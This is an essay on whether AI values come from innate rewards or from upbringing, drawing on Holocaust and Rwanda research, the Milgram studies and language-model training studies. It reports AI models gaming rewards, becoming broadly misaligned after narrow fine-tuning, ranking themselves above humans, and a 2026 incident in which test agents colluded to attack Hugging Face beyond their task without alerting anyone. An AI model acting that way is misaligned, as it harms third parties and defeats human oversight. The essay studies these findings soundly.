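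The effects of real genes and upbringings also don't simply add up. In the earlier example, a gene that strengthened the desire for admiring smiles would make learner A share more food but make learner B raid more. Drives that everyone has to the same degree have zero heritability, even if genes build them entirely, so twin studies would miss some of the drives that an engineer most needs to copy.

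A recent study of lifespan shows how much surroundings matter. Earlier twin studies had put the heritability of lifespan at about 20–25%. Ben Shenhar and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and twin data to remove the effect of deaths from outside causes, such as infections and accidents. This raised the estimate to about 50%, although the twins' genes were the same in both calculations.

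### Why an AI could fall outside the human range

Human societies seem to vary most in how they treat outsiders, and much less in whether they value helping relatives and allies. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on AI alignment, gives a reason to expect such a pattern. It argues that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly condemn killing everyone, for example, but leave many other questions open, so a great many sets of values are consistent with them. The essay adds that these intuitions become unpredictable in situations far from those in which they evolved.

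Even this range may understate how far upbringing could move an AI's values, because all human upbringings have a lot in common. Everyone has a body that tires and hurts, spends years depending on adults, and eventually dies. Nobody is powerful enough to do without other people. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Comparing cultures can't show how these conditions affect values, because the conditions are the same in every culture, just as a study of one society couldn't have shown the 20-point gap.

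Some moral universals may depend more on the conditions people live in than on their drives. If Curry and colleagues are right that morality solves problems of cooperation, people everywhere value returning favours partly because everyone sooner or later needs one. An AI that could copy itself and do its own repairs might rarely need favours from humans. In experiments in 15 small-scale societies, people tended to offer strangers less where families depended less on outsiders, which hints that needing others less weakens such values. Extending this trend to a machine is very speculative, but an AI that needed nobody would be even less dependent on others than the Machiguenga, whose families were among the most self-sufficient in the study.

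The range of values across human cultures is a lower bound on how far a change of upbringing could move values, but it doesn't predict how much AIs will vary. People differ in their genes as well as their upbringing, whereas a developer could give every copy of an AI the same reward function and training. The copies might then agree with one another more closely than any two human siblings do, and the values they share might be ones no human society has ever held.

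## Atrocities committed by psychologically ordinary people

Adults sometimes do things that everyone around them in childhood would have called wrong, and this change in behavior can take less than a day. An AI could likewise learn good values in training and then act against them when its situation changes. The best-documented human cases are mass killings, because courts and historians have investigated in detail who took part.

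### A police battalion in Poland

In June 1942 Germany sent Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 men from Hamburg, to occupied Poland. German investigators interrogated 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the historian Christopher Browning used those interrogations to work out who the men were. According to his *One Day in Jozefow* (1991), the rank and file were 39 years old on average, and the army considered them too old for the front. Many had been dockers, truck drivers or salesmen. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all the men had grown up before it took power, and Hamburg was one of the least Nazified cities in Germany.

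On 13 July the battalion drove to the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he gave the orders. The men were to pick out the young Jewish men for forced labour and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp then said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men came forward.

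In the forest, each policeman in the first firing squads walked beside the person he was about to shoot. Some men asked to stop after a round or two, and others aimed to miss or stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Most kept shooting until the end. In *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in 2024), Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the battalion did not become killers.

Refusing had consequences, but they were not severe. One man who would not shoot got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who openly objected went home to Hamburg after a few months, and his superiors there promoted him. David Kitterman collected other cases of Germans who refused to execute civilians in *Those Who Said “No!”* (1988). Browning writes that in 45 years of trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment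 defendants said they had feared.

The men who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings easier. The battalion went on to hunt down Jews hiding in the forests and force others onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Decades later, the men were still horrified by the shootings but spoke of the trains with almost no sense of responsibility. Altogether, the battalion helped to kill about 83,000 people.

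### Whether hatred or the group made them kill

Browning puts most weight on conformity. The battalion had to carry out the shooting whether or not any particular man took part, so a man who stepped out was leaving an awful job to his comrades. He also risked being isolated from them in a hostile country. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, rather than that killing was wrong, because they didn't want to reproach the others. This protected their friendships but also confirmed the idea that a good man was tough enough to shoot.

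The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen rejected this explanation. He debated Browning at a symposium in Washington, published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen held that well before Hitler, most Germans had come to believe that Jews were evil and dangerous and had to be eliminated from Germany, and that the killers thought they were doing something just. He pointed to their enthusiasm. One member of the battalion recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that officers had to turn some away. Some men ordered photographs of the killings as souvenirs. On a death march near the end of the war, guards killed 275 of 580 Jewish women after an order to treat the prisoners well, but killed none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

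Browning agreed that many ordinary Germans had killed and that they had usually had a choice, but he doubted that a special German hatred was necessary. The battalion included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture, and they seem to have behaved like the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because only one German witness said they were present at every action. Browning infers the rest from memoirs that two of them later wrote, which list every small act of defiance but never mention Jews. He has better evidence from a police post in Mir, in present-day Belarus, where a Jewish man named Oswald Rufeisen passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter. Rufeisen reported that three of the 13 policemen never joined the killing of Jews, and he thought the policemen in general regarded it as dirty work. The battalion Browning studied also interrupted a trip to the cinema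 to shoot 12 to 15 elderly Poles in reprisal for an attack on a policeman.

If Goldhagen is right, the men's upbringing had taught them to hate, and an AI with a better upbringing should be much safer. He adds that democracy and re-education changed Germany within a few decades. If Browning is right, people raised decently can still do terrible things when everyone around them does, so designers would also have to worry about who the AI is around later. On the evidence, they could both be partly right. Goldhagen better explains the cruelty and the selection of victims, while Browning better explains why so many men were sickened by the work and did it anyway.

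### How many people took part in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Some officials later claimed there had been three million perpetrators, more than the entire adult Hutu population.

Scott Straus made a more careful estimate in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide* (2004). He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed, and asked how many people had joined their attack and from how many localities. Only one said he had attacked alone. On average, there were 22 attackers from each of the country's smallest administrative units. Straus multiplied this by the 5,852 units where he thought genocide had occurred, which gave about 129,000 attackers. He then allowed for soldiers and for people who joined on other days, partly by informed guesswork, and estimated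 a total of 175,000 to 210,000, or 14–17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

Later estimates are higher. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (2023), Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell matched records from about 1.6 million trials in local courts, which had found roughly 230,000 people guilty of violence and more than 600,000 others guilty only of property crimes. Omar McDoom, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, says in *Social networks and close quarters* (2021) that one in four Hutu men organised or committed at least one act of violence.

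McDoom stresses that the other three did not, and he looked for differences between those who took part and those who didn't. In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide* (2013), he mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents of one community. Men were more likely to have joined in if a larger share of their household or neighbours had done so. The typical participant was a middle-aged man with a wife and children, and McDoom found that killers had larger social networks than other people. Neighbours resemble each other and hear about the same chances to loot, so the map doesn't prove that they persuaded one another. But these findings are evidence against the idea that the killers were mostly loners or misfits.

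Individual differences still mattered. McDoom told Science News that he suspects some men wanted to defend the country and others wanted a neighbour's possessions. A small group probably did most of the killing. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they committed about a quarter of 500,000 killings, and some 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots must have committed the rest.

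### Obedience in the laboratory

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Their job was to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to the strongest shock, labelled 450 volts.

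| Arrangement | Volunteers who went to the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| The man is in another room | 65% |
| The man is in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer must hold the man's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer does another part of the task | 93% |
| Two other apparent volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |
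| The volunteer chooses how strong the shocks are | 3% |

Few of the volunteers wanted to hurt anyone, since almost all chose mild shocks when they could set the level themselves. Distance from the victim and a division of labour made it easier to do harm, as they did for the policemen who loaded the trains. Peers could lead volunteers to give stronger or weaker shocks. When two actors kept proposing stronger shocks and no authority insisted, volunteers on average raised the level about half as much as the actors proposed.

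Later researchers have repeated only part of the procedure, because the original distressed people so much. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the man first demands to be let out, because most people who went past that point in Milgram's study had continued to the maximum voltage. Burger found that 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 90% of 80 people in Poland reached 150 volts. However, Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's unpublished records that volunteers who believed the man was really in pain were more likely to stop. Milgram's figure of 65% therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request.

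The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers continued when they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of the science, and they doubt that the experiments are about blind obedience. The experimenter had four set phrases for people who hesitated, and only the last, which told volunteers they had no choice, was plainly an order. In Burger's study, nobody who heard it carried on. Other phrases, which appealed to the needs of the experiment, often worked. If Haslam and Reicher are right, an AI with human drives could resist orders very well and still do great harm for a project it believed in.

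The Stanford prison study of 1971 used to be the other main piece of evidence. Philip Zimbardo randomly divided male students into guards and prisoners, and stopped the study after six days because some guards had become so cruel. Browning relies on it, noting an "uncanny resemblance" between the guards and the battalion. About a third of the guards were cruel, others merely followed the rules, and two were kind. But Thibault Le Texier (2019) went through the study's archives and interviewed participants. He found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, and that guards thought they were helping to run the experiment and did not know they were subjects. The student who acted as warden pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. The study is therefore poor evidence that a uniform and a role are enough to make people cruel, though it is some evidence for Haslam and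 Reicher's claim about helping a cause.

### How ordinary drives can reward killing

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further and argue that most people who commit violence feel they ought to, because it punishes a wrong, defends the group or restores someone's honour. A father who beats his son for disobedience may believe it is his duty to the boy. The killers Goldhagen describes fit this account, as do Rwandans who killed because they thought they were defending their country. If Fiske and Rai are right, a stronger sense of duty would not by itself make an AI safer.

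A more familiar explanation is that killers stop seeing their victims as human. Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that this matters for only some violence. People who saw a victim as less human were more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm someone they thought deserved it. Revenge requires a victim who can suffer and understand why. Alexander Landry and colleagues (2022) found a similar mixture in Nazi propaganda, which portrayed Jews as less and less able to feel in the years before the Holocaust. Once the killing had begun, it portrayed them more as people who plan and act deliberately, which fits a dangerous enemy better than an animal.

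Byrnes's theory suggests how someone could learn not to empathise with a victim. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that people are constantly deciding, mostly without realising it, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, depending largely on which feels better. On this account, a policeman would feel slightly better each time his attention moved from the victim's face to aiming his rifle, and that relief would strengthen the habit of looking away.

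Approval reward can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policeman gets a reward of 0.3 from his comrades' respect if he shoots and −0.3 from their contempt if he refuses. Noticing the victim's fear gives him −0.4. Shooting would still give him more total reward than refusing.

| What he does | Approval | Sympathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and leaves | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
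| Shoots and sees a frightened person | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Shoots after learning not to see one | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

He has ordinary sympathy and hates the first shooting, but refusing would feel even worse. After enough shootings, the job becomes mildly rewarding. Making his sympathy five times stronger would raise the penalty for noticing to 2, and he would refuse on the first day, but the bottom row would not change. A designer who only increased an AI's sympathy would also give it a stronger motive to learn to look away, and would need a way to prevent that.

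Byrnes's plan to leave out schadenfreude would remove much of the cruelty that Goldhagen describes, because the AI could not enjoy an enemy's pain. It would not help with the reluctant policeman in the table, who does not need to hate anyone. What matters in his case is whose approval he wants. The lieutenant who refused at Józefów owned a business at home and did not care about promotion. He was also the only one to mention that he had known many Jews. An AI might similarly refuse if it took pride in the approval of people outside its immediate group, but one that worked mostly among other AIs could come to care more about the other AIs' approval.

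### Refusers, rescuers and the decline of violence

The same drives also produced people who risked their lives for strangers. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised more than 28,000 non-Jews who saved Jews. Samuel and Pearl Oliner (1988) interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 people from the same countries who had not rescued anyone. The rescuers remembered their parents hitting them less and more often explaining why something was wrong. They also remembered being taught that duties extend to all kinds of people. This is some of the most direct evidence that upbringing can prepare a person for an extreme situation, but it is shaky because the interviews took place about 40 years after the war, and people who have done something admirable may remember their parents kindly.

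Circumstances mattered for rescuers as well. About two-thirds first helped because somebody asked them to. Social ties drew people into rescue, just as they drew Rwandan men into killing, so a situation can make people better as well as worse.

Some forms of violence have also become much rarer, although human genes have changed very little over the same period. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide killed about 20 in every 100,000 people a year in late medieval England, compared with about one today. Courts, police, schooling and wealth may all have contributed. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) found no clear downward trend in war, because the worst wars are so rare and so deadly that several quiet decades are weak evidence of a decline. Still, the fall in homicide shows that a society can greatly reduce killing without altering anyone's innate drives, and designers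 could hope to achieve as much through an AI's training and surroundings.

### From people to copies of one mind

These cases show that human drives and a normal childhood are not enough to guarantee decency, since people with psychopathy are far too rare to account for the number of killers in Poland or Rwanda. The figures do not measure how often a well-chosen upbringing would fail. More than 80% of the battalion killed, but historians study that battalion because of what it did, and most people are never ordered to kill. Nobody had raised the men to refuse such an order, either.

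A low failure rate would be more worrying in an AI than in people if developers trained one mind and then copied it. Suppose a certain upbringing has a 1% chance of producing a mind that would join in an atrocity. If developers raised 1,000 minds separately, and the failures were independent, they would expect about ten to join in. The rest could refuse to help, warn somebody or stop them. If developers raised one mind and made 1,000 copies, the expected number would still be ten, but there would be a 99% chance that none would join in and a 1% chance that all of them would, leaving nobody to object.

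Milgram's results suggest that people are much more likely to refuse after seeing others refuse. When volunteers saw two other people refuse, full obedience fell from 65% to 10%. At Józefów, ten or twelve men stepped out only after one man had done so and Trapp had protected him. A group of identical minds in the same situation might have no first refuser.

Copies would also, between them, run into rare situations much more often than one person would. A person who had 20 conversations a day for 70 years would have about half a million. If they did something terrible in an average of one conversation per million, they would more likely than not die without ever having done so. Copies with the same rate that held ten million conversations a day between them would do something terrible about ten times a day.

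Copying makes safety testing easier because testers can put thousands of copies through a simulation of the Józefów massacre before releasing any, which no one could do with a child. But testers would have to think of the situation first, and copies that keep learning might change after the test. Developers could also train several AIs with different upbringings so that the same pressure would be less likely to make all of them give in. That would cost more, and it would work only if the upbringings differed in ways that affect whether an AI gives in.

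## Learning values from human text instead of from innate rewards

A large language model is nearly the opposite of the AI Byrnes has in mind. It learns from more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, much of it about what people love, resent and think is right, but nobody gives it hunger, loneliness or a liking for smiles. If such a model ended up with human values, an AI could presumably get them from culture without innate drives.

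### What text and reward each contribute

Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, the model has to learn a lot about grief. The developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Finally, they usually have the model produce its own answers, and they reward the better ones. The reward may come from human ratings, from an automatic check such as whether a program runs, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what people would prefer.

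Training with reward usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. In the standard idealisation, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set it out, a model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose two models are asked to name the greatest thing in the world and can answer only "love" or "freedom". Both get one more point of reward for "love" than for "freedom". With β = 1, this multiplies each model's odds of answering "love" by about 2.7.

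| | Says "love" before the reward | Says "love" after it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 89% |
| Model B | 25% | 48% |

Model B still slightly favours freedom, although its reward favours love. A larger β would make the starting point matter less.

The choice of words comes from a real case. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. One developer had used the same human preferences to train a reward model of each kind. When scoring answers for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. Among their ten top-scoring words, the study's Gemma-based models averaged five about relationships and none about individual success or independence, while its Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. The researchers traced the difference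 to pretraining and found it surprisingly durable when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

So a reward function learned from text depends on that text, much as values can depend on upbringing. That is a problem for the idea of finding an AI's concepts of emotion and attaching rewards to them, because the concepts would also depend on what the AI had read.

Fine-tuning also has a large effect on the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points after pretraining. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real conversations between people and a chatbot raised the probability that it would take a neutral position on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on another popular dataset made it more supportive of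 immigration instead. Later training on human preferences usually changed these positions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. The positions moved more when the researchers made the two kinds of answer express more different values.

It can be hard to remove a value that a model has already learned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in 11 proportions. The models generally exaggerated any imbalance in the mixture, but less when training ended with reinforcement learning. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed an existing preference, but reinforcement learning sometimes couldn't remove a strong one with any mixture.

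Liu and colleagues point out that their reinforcement learning method learns from differences in reward among the model's own answers. A model that nearly always gives the same answer therefore has little to learn from, much like learner B, who never tries sharing. This limits where Byrnes's expectation that later rewards will erase the effects of childhood applies, at least for small models trained in this way.

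### Viteri's argument for nurture

Scott Viteri, an alignment researcher, argues in *Nature &lt; Nurture for AIs* that a sufficiently capable AI depends more on its training data and training procedure than on its machinery. He thinks an AI with the equivalent of a human childhood, including a loving mother and peers to play with, would be less alien than most people in his field expect.

His main reason is that few kinds of mind work well. Separate neural networks trained to recognise images tend to develop the same parts, such as detectors for curves. He argues that values are built out of concepts, so the pressure that makes concepts converge should make values converge too. To invent today's AI, octopuses would first have needed computers, factories and a world economy. They could have built those only by learning to cooperate in very large groups, so he expects they would have had reasonably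 human values by then.

He also appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will say about it than studying the model's internal connections. He concludes that alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

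Viteri doesn't think this makes AI safe by default. An AI could become powerful long before competition had made it wise, and it might kill people while still immature and regret it later. He also admits a gap in the argument, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well.

Some of Viteri's disagreement with Byrnes is over what "nature" and "nurture" mean. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, including whatever turns events into rewards, while Byrnes counts the reward function as the AI's nature. In the comments, Byrnes asks Viteri to picture a robot in a loving home that wanders about until it finds a chessboard, then plays chess against itself for ten years. Living in a child's surroundings doesn't give the robot a childhood, because it doesn't want what a child wants.

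Byrnes also asked about an AI with a human sociopath's brain, raised in a body like ours by a loving family. Viteri agreed that it would grow up to be a sociopath. He then narrowed his claim to AIs above a level of competence that he had not yet specified. Byrnes replied that cruel people can be extremely competent.

### Saying "I'm hungry"

Byrnes's strongest objection is that an AI trained to predict human behavior would learn to say "I'm hungry" when a person in that situation would probably say so, whatever its own state. Suppose an AI learns by predicting what comes next in a video of a family at home, and its designers also give it a signal that means "I am hungry". The signal doesn't help it predict the video, so the AI learns to ignore it.

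Reinforcement learning can change this. Suppose the family says "I'm hungry" 80% of the time when dinner is late and 10% of the time otherwise, and that the AI's hunger signal is a low battery. The designers add a reward of 1 for being charged when the battery is low. Whenever the AI says "I'm hungry", somebody plugs it in, but it receives a penalty of 0.2 for interrupting them. Saying the words therefore gives it a net reward of 0.8 when the battery is low and -0.2 when it is full.

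| | Says it after learning to predict | Says it after enough learning from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner late, battery full | 80% | Almost never |
| Dinner late, battery low | 80% | Almost always |
| Dinner on time, battery full | 10% | Almost never |
| Dinner on time, battery low | 10% | Almost always |

So the objection doesn't hold for every system that starts by predicting text or video. But the AI now pays attention to its battery only because someone wrote a reward that depends on it, which supports Byrnes's more general point. If the reward were for finished code instead, the AI would learn to pay attention to its battery only when running out of power could keep it from finishing the code. Reinforcement learning makes a model pay attention to whatever affects its reward, and today's rewards are mostly for completed tasks and answers that people like.

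Viteri suggested an alternative in which a model acts to make its surroundings easier to predict. Another commenter objected that the simplest way for the model to do that would be to break its own sensors.

### The values that language models express

If a model can generate the sentence "I am hungry" without being hungry, it can also generate "I value kindness" without being motivated by kindness. Most research on the values of language models has to rely on such statements.

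In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences are at least consistent. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model's preferences among three outcomes are circular if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices were circular for less than 1%. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report that some models valued themselves above humans.

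Consistency is some evidence against the view that models just repeat disconnected opinions. But a model that predicted one particular character's answers well would also be consistent, and the test doesn't show whether a model would act on its answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites research in which models' forced-choice answers differed from their open-ended ones and changed with small differences in wording.

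According to the same paper, studies have repeatedly found that models' answers to value surveys resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, even when researchers ask in another language. But in one study, GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India alongside language models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, and some models expressed different values in different languages.

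Models also encode some information about the values of cultures whose answers they don't normally give. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared 43 countries by how similarly models represent them internally and by how similarly their people answered the World Values Survey. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, while geographic distance had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey measure. A model can have this information without being motivated by it, just as the simulated monkey could see its partner's hunger and still kept the food.

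The values that models express in surveys mostly fall within the human range. But surveys are a weak test for a system that learned from human writing and can imitate many different people. A better test is to see how the system's conduct changes when its training changes.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. This spread of harmful behavior beyond the narrow task used in training is called emergent misalignment.

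In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to express odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, while models fine-tuned to express popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model infers malice from the examples and moves away from the character of a helpful assistant. If so, the associations in human writing affect both what a model knows and what it learns from an example.

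*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead explains the effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. Both explanations could be partly true, but erosion alone doesn't easily explain why training on odd tastes did harm when training on popular ones didn't, or why the way trainers describe the examples matters.

That description strongly affects what the model learns. In Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment, a model learned from answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example came with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English without the instruction, though still often in capitals. The researchers think the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training changed the model's general behaviour less. Similarly, models that learned to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil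 assistant" showed far less misconduct once the instruction was removed, though they still wrote insecure code. Instructions that didn't describe the bad behaviour didn't help.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, likewise asked models for the unwanted behaviour during training. In four settings, the models learned less of it and still learned most of the intended abilities.

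### The same reward under two descriptions

Anthropic's November 2025 study is closer to the question of innate rewards than the experiments with code and Spanish, because its model learned from reward instead of copying examples. After the model learned to cheat on tasks, it also misbehaved in other ways. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that framing the cheating as permitted cut this misalignment by 75–90%.

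A model rewarded for forbidden cheating apparently learned something like "I am the kind of AI that breaks rules", while a model rewarded for the same cheating when it was permitted learned something closer to "this is how the exercise works". Children may make a similar distinction. A child who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually become a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game.

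An engineer who knew only the reward function could not have predicted which disposition would result. Learners A and B came to want different things because their societies rewarded different acts, whereas these models were rewarded for the same act and differed only in what they had been told about it. How trainers explain a reward is therefore part of an AI's upbringing, and it is easy to change.

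The remedy may be less complete than the figures suggest. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misconduct in models that otherwise behaved well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it. Shard theory would predict this danger of a habit that stays inactive throughout testing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers also report what they call suggestive evidence that learning to cheat on coding tasks makes a model more deceptive.

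An incident in July 2026 shows that moral knowledge may have little effect on a model that is trying to pass a test. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to do as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the reasoning of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, and classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and none tried to alert a human. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The men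 at Józefów may have thought similarly about their peers. Agents also considered how much of their task budget was left, so they did attend to a signal about their own state when it affected their chances. METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, but we would expect it if rewards for passing tests had outweighed the morals in the training text.

### Human rewards with a childhood of text and video

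Language models are an imperfect guide to Byrnes's brain-like AGI because they behave like people largely by imitating them. The AGI would instead use text and video to learn what the world is like, and its rewards would determine what it wanted to do with that knowledge. A detective can read hundreds of murder confessions without wanting to kill anyone, and likewise an AI that doesn't imitate wouldn't become kind by reading about kindness. It would therefore depend more heavily on having the right rewards than a language model does.

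The text an AI had read would still affect what its innate rewards taught it. Suppose the AI gets approval reward when its developer thanks it for telling him something unwelcome. If it thinks of itself as an honest adviser, it may come to take pride in honesty. If it thinks of itself as the clever servant in a comedy, who manages his master by choosing when to speak, the same thanks may teach it to manage the developer. Human writing contains many characters of both kinds, and many stories about robots that turn on their makers.

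An AI raised on text would also learn the words for hunger and comfort before it felt either, whereas a baby feels both for months before it understands the words. In Byrnes's account, a thought assessor learns which concepts go with an inborn reaction while that reaction is happening. If text about a frightened child never set off the reaction, the assessor would learn nothing from it, and the AI could have a rich concept of fear with no feeling attached. Video might work better, since faces and voices could set off inborn detectors.

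Rewards added later might attach to these concepts quickly, because the concepts would already be there. They might also attach to the wrong ones, as when a model treated a taste for bad recorder music as a sign of malice. No experiment has yet tested humanlike social rewards on a model already trained on text, so we don't know which would happen more often. The AI would probably talk like a considerate person from the beginning, so its developers would have to look at its actions to judge whether the rewards had worked.

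## Proposals to raise an AI in a simulated or robotic childhood

An AI can learn from text what comfort is without being comforted. Some researchers therefore propose giving an AI a childhood, with caregivers who respond to what it does. This idea was proposed before the term "artificial intelligence" was coined.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of trying to program an adult's. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try to build a better one.

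The caregiver in Turing's plan is a teacher. The machine might have no legs or eyes, but Turing wasn't too worried about that, because Helen Keller's case showed that education is possible if teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. The only motive he described for the machine was a response to reward and punishment signals.

Turing saw that a machine would learn very slowly from rewards and punishments alone. Suppose it has to learn a 250-word poem by guessing, and each word could be any of about 1,000. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a word, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the poem takes about 2,500 answers. If half the answers are "no" and every "no" is a blow, the pupil receives about 1,250 blows to learn a poem that the teacher could read aloud in two minutes. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could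 give orders. For the same reason, praise can't teach an AI a value as detailed as honesty unless the AI already has most of the concept from watching and listening.

Turing taught a "child machine" a few things, but he thought his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wanted a machine that could converse like a person, and he didn't discuss whether it would care about anyone.

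### Robots with human caregivers

Rodney Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building a robot called Cog in 1993. It had a head, a torso and arms, because Brooks thought a humanlike mind would need a humanlike body and human company. Cog learned to point at things by moving its arm, seeing where the arm went, and correcting the error.

In the late 1990s, one of those students, Cynthia Breazeal, built Kismet, a robotic head with big eyes and movable ears and lips. She designed it so that people would treat it as an infant. It had drives for company, stimulation and rest, each with a comfortable range. It looked sad when nobody came near, and it looked annoyed and turned away when somebody waved a toy too close to its face. Visitors spoke to it in exaggerated baby talk, and it could distinguish praise from scolding by the melody of the voice. But Breazeal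 had programmed most of these reactions, and Kismet learned very little from the people who interacted with it.

European researchers developed the iCub, a robot about the size of a three-year-old, and dozens of laboratories now use it. Anthony Morse and colleagues (2015) taught it words with a method that psychologists use with toddlers. They repeatedly showed it one toy on its left and another on its right. Then they took the toys away and said a new word while directing its attention to one of the empty places. The robot linked the word to the toy that had been there, but changing its posture disrupted this learning. The researchers then found the same effect in infants.

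A body can therefore affect what a learner learns from a teacher. But the field of developmental robotics has mainly produced skills such as reaching, following someone's gaze and naming objects. Some groups have given the iCub robot a form of curiosity. No group has reported raising a robot in a family for years and finding out what it came to want.

### A virtual preschool and a real family

In 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool". The AI would control a body in a virtual world and spend its time as a four-year-old does, building with blocks, drawing, acting out stories and talking to teachers, who would be people controlling their own characters. A preschool requires many abilities at once, so a program designed for one narrow test would do badly there.

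Goertzel's team built more modest software, which ran virtual dogs in the online world Second Life. The dogs learned tricks that players demonstrated and rewarded. Later software gave virtual characters needs such as energy, competence and affiliation with others.

A preschool would do little for an AI that didn't care whether its teachers were pleased. In their 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues addressed this by proposing that engineers work out the human social drives and install them in an AI, which a loving family would then raise. Nobody has built such an AI, but it would have the machinery that Yudkowsky said kind parents rely on.

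### Growing up in a simulated world

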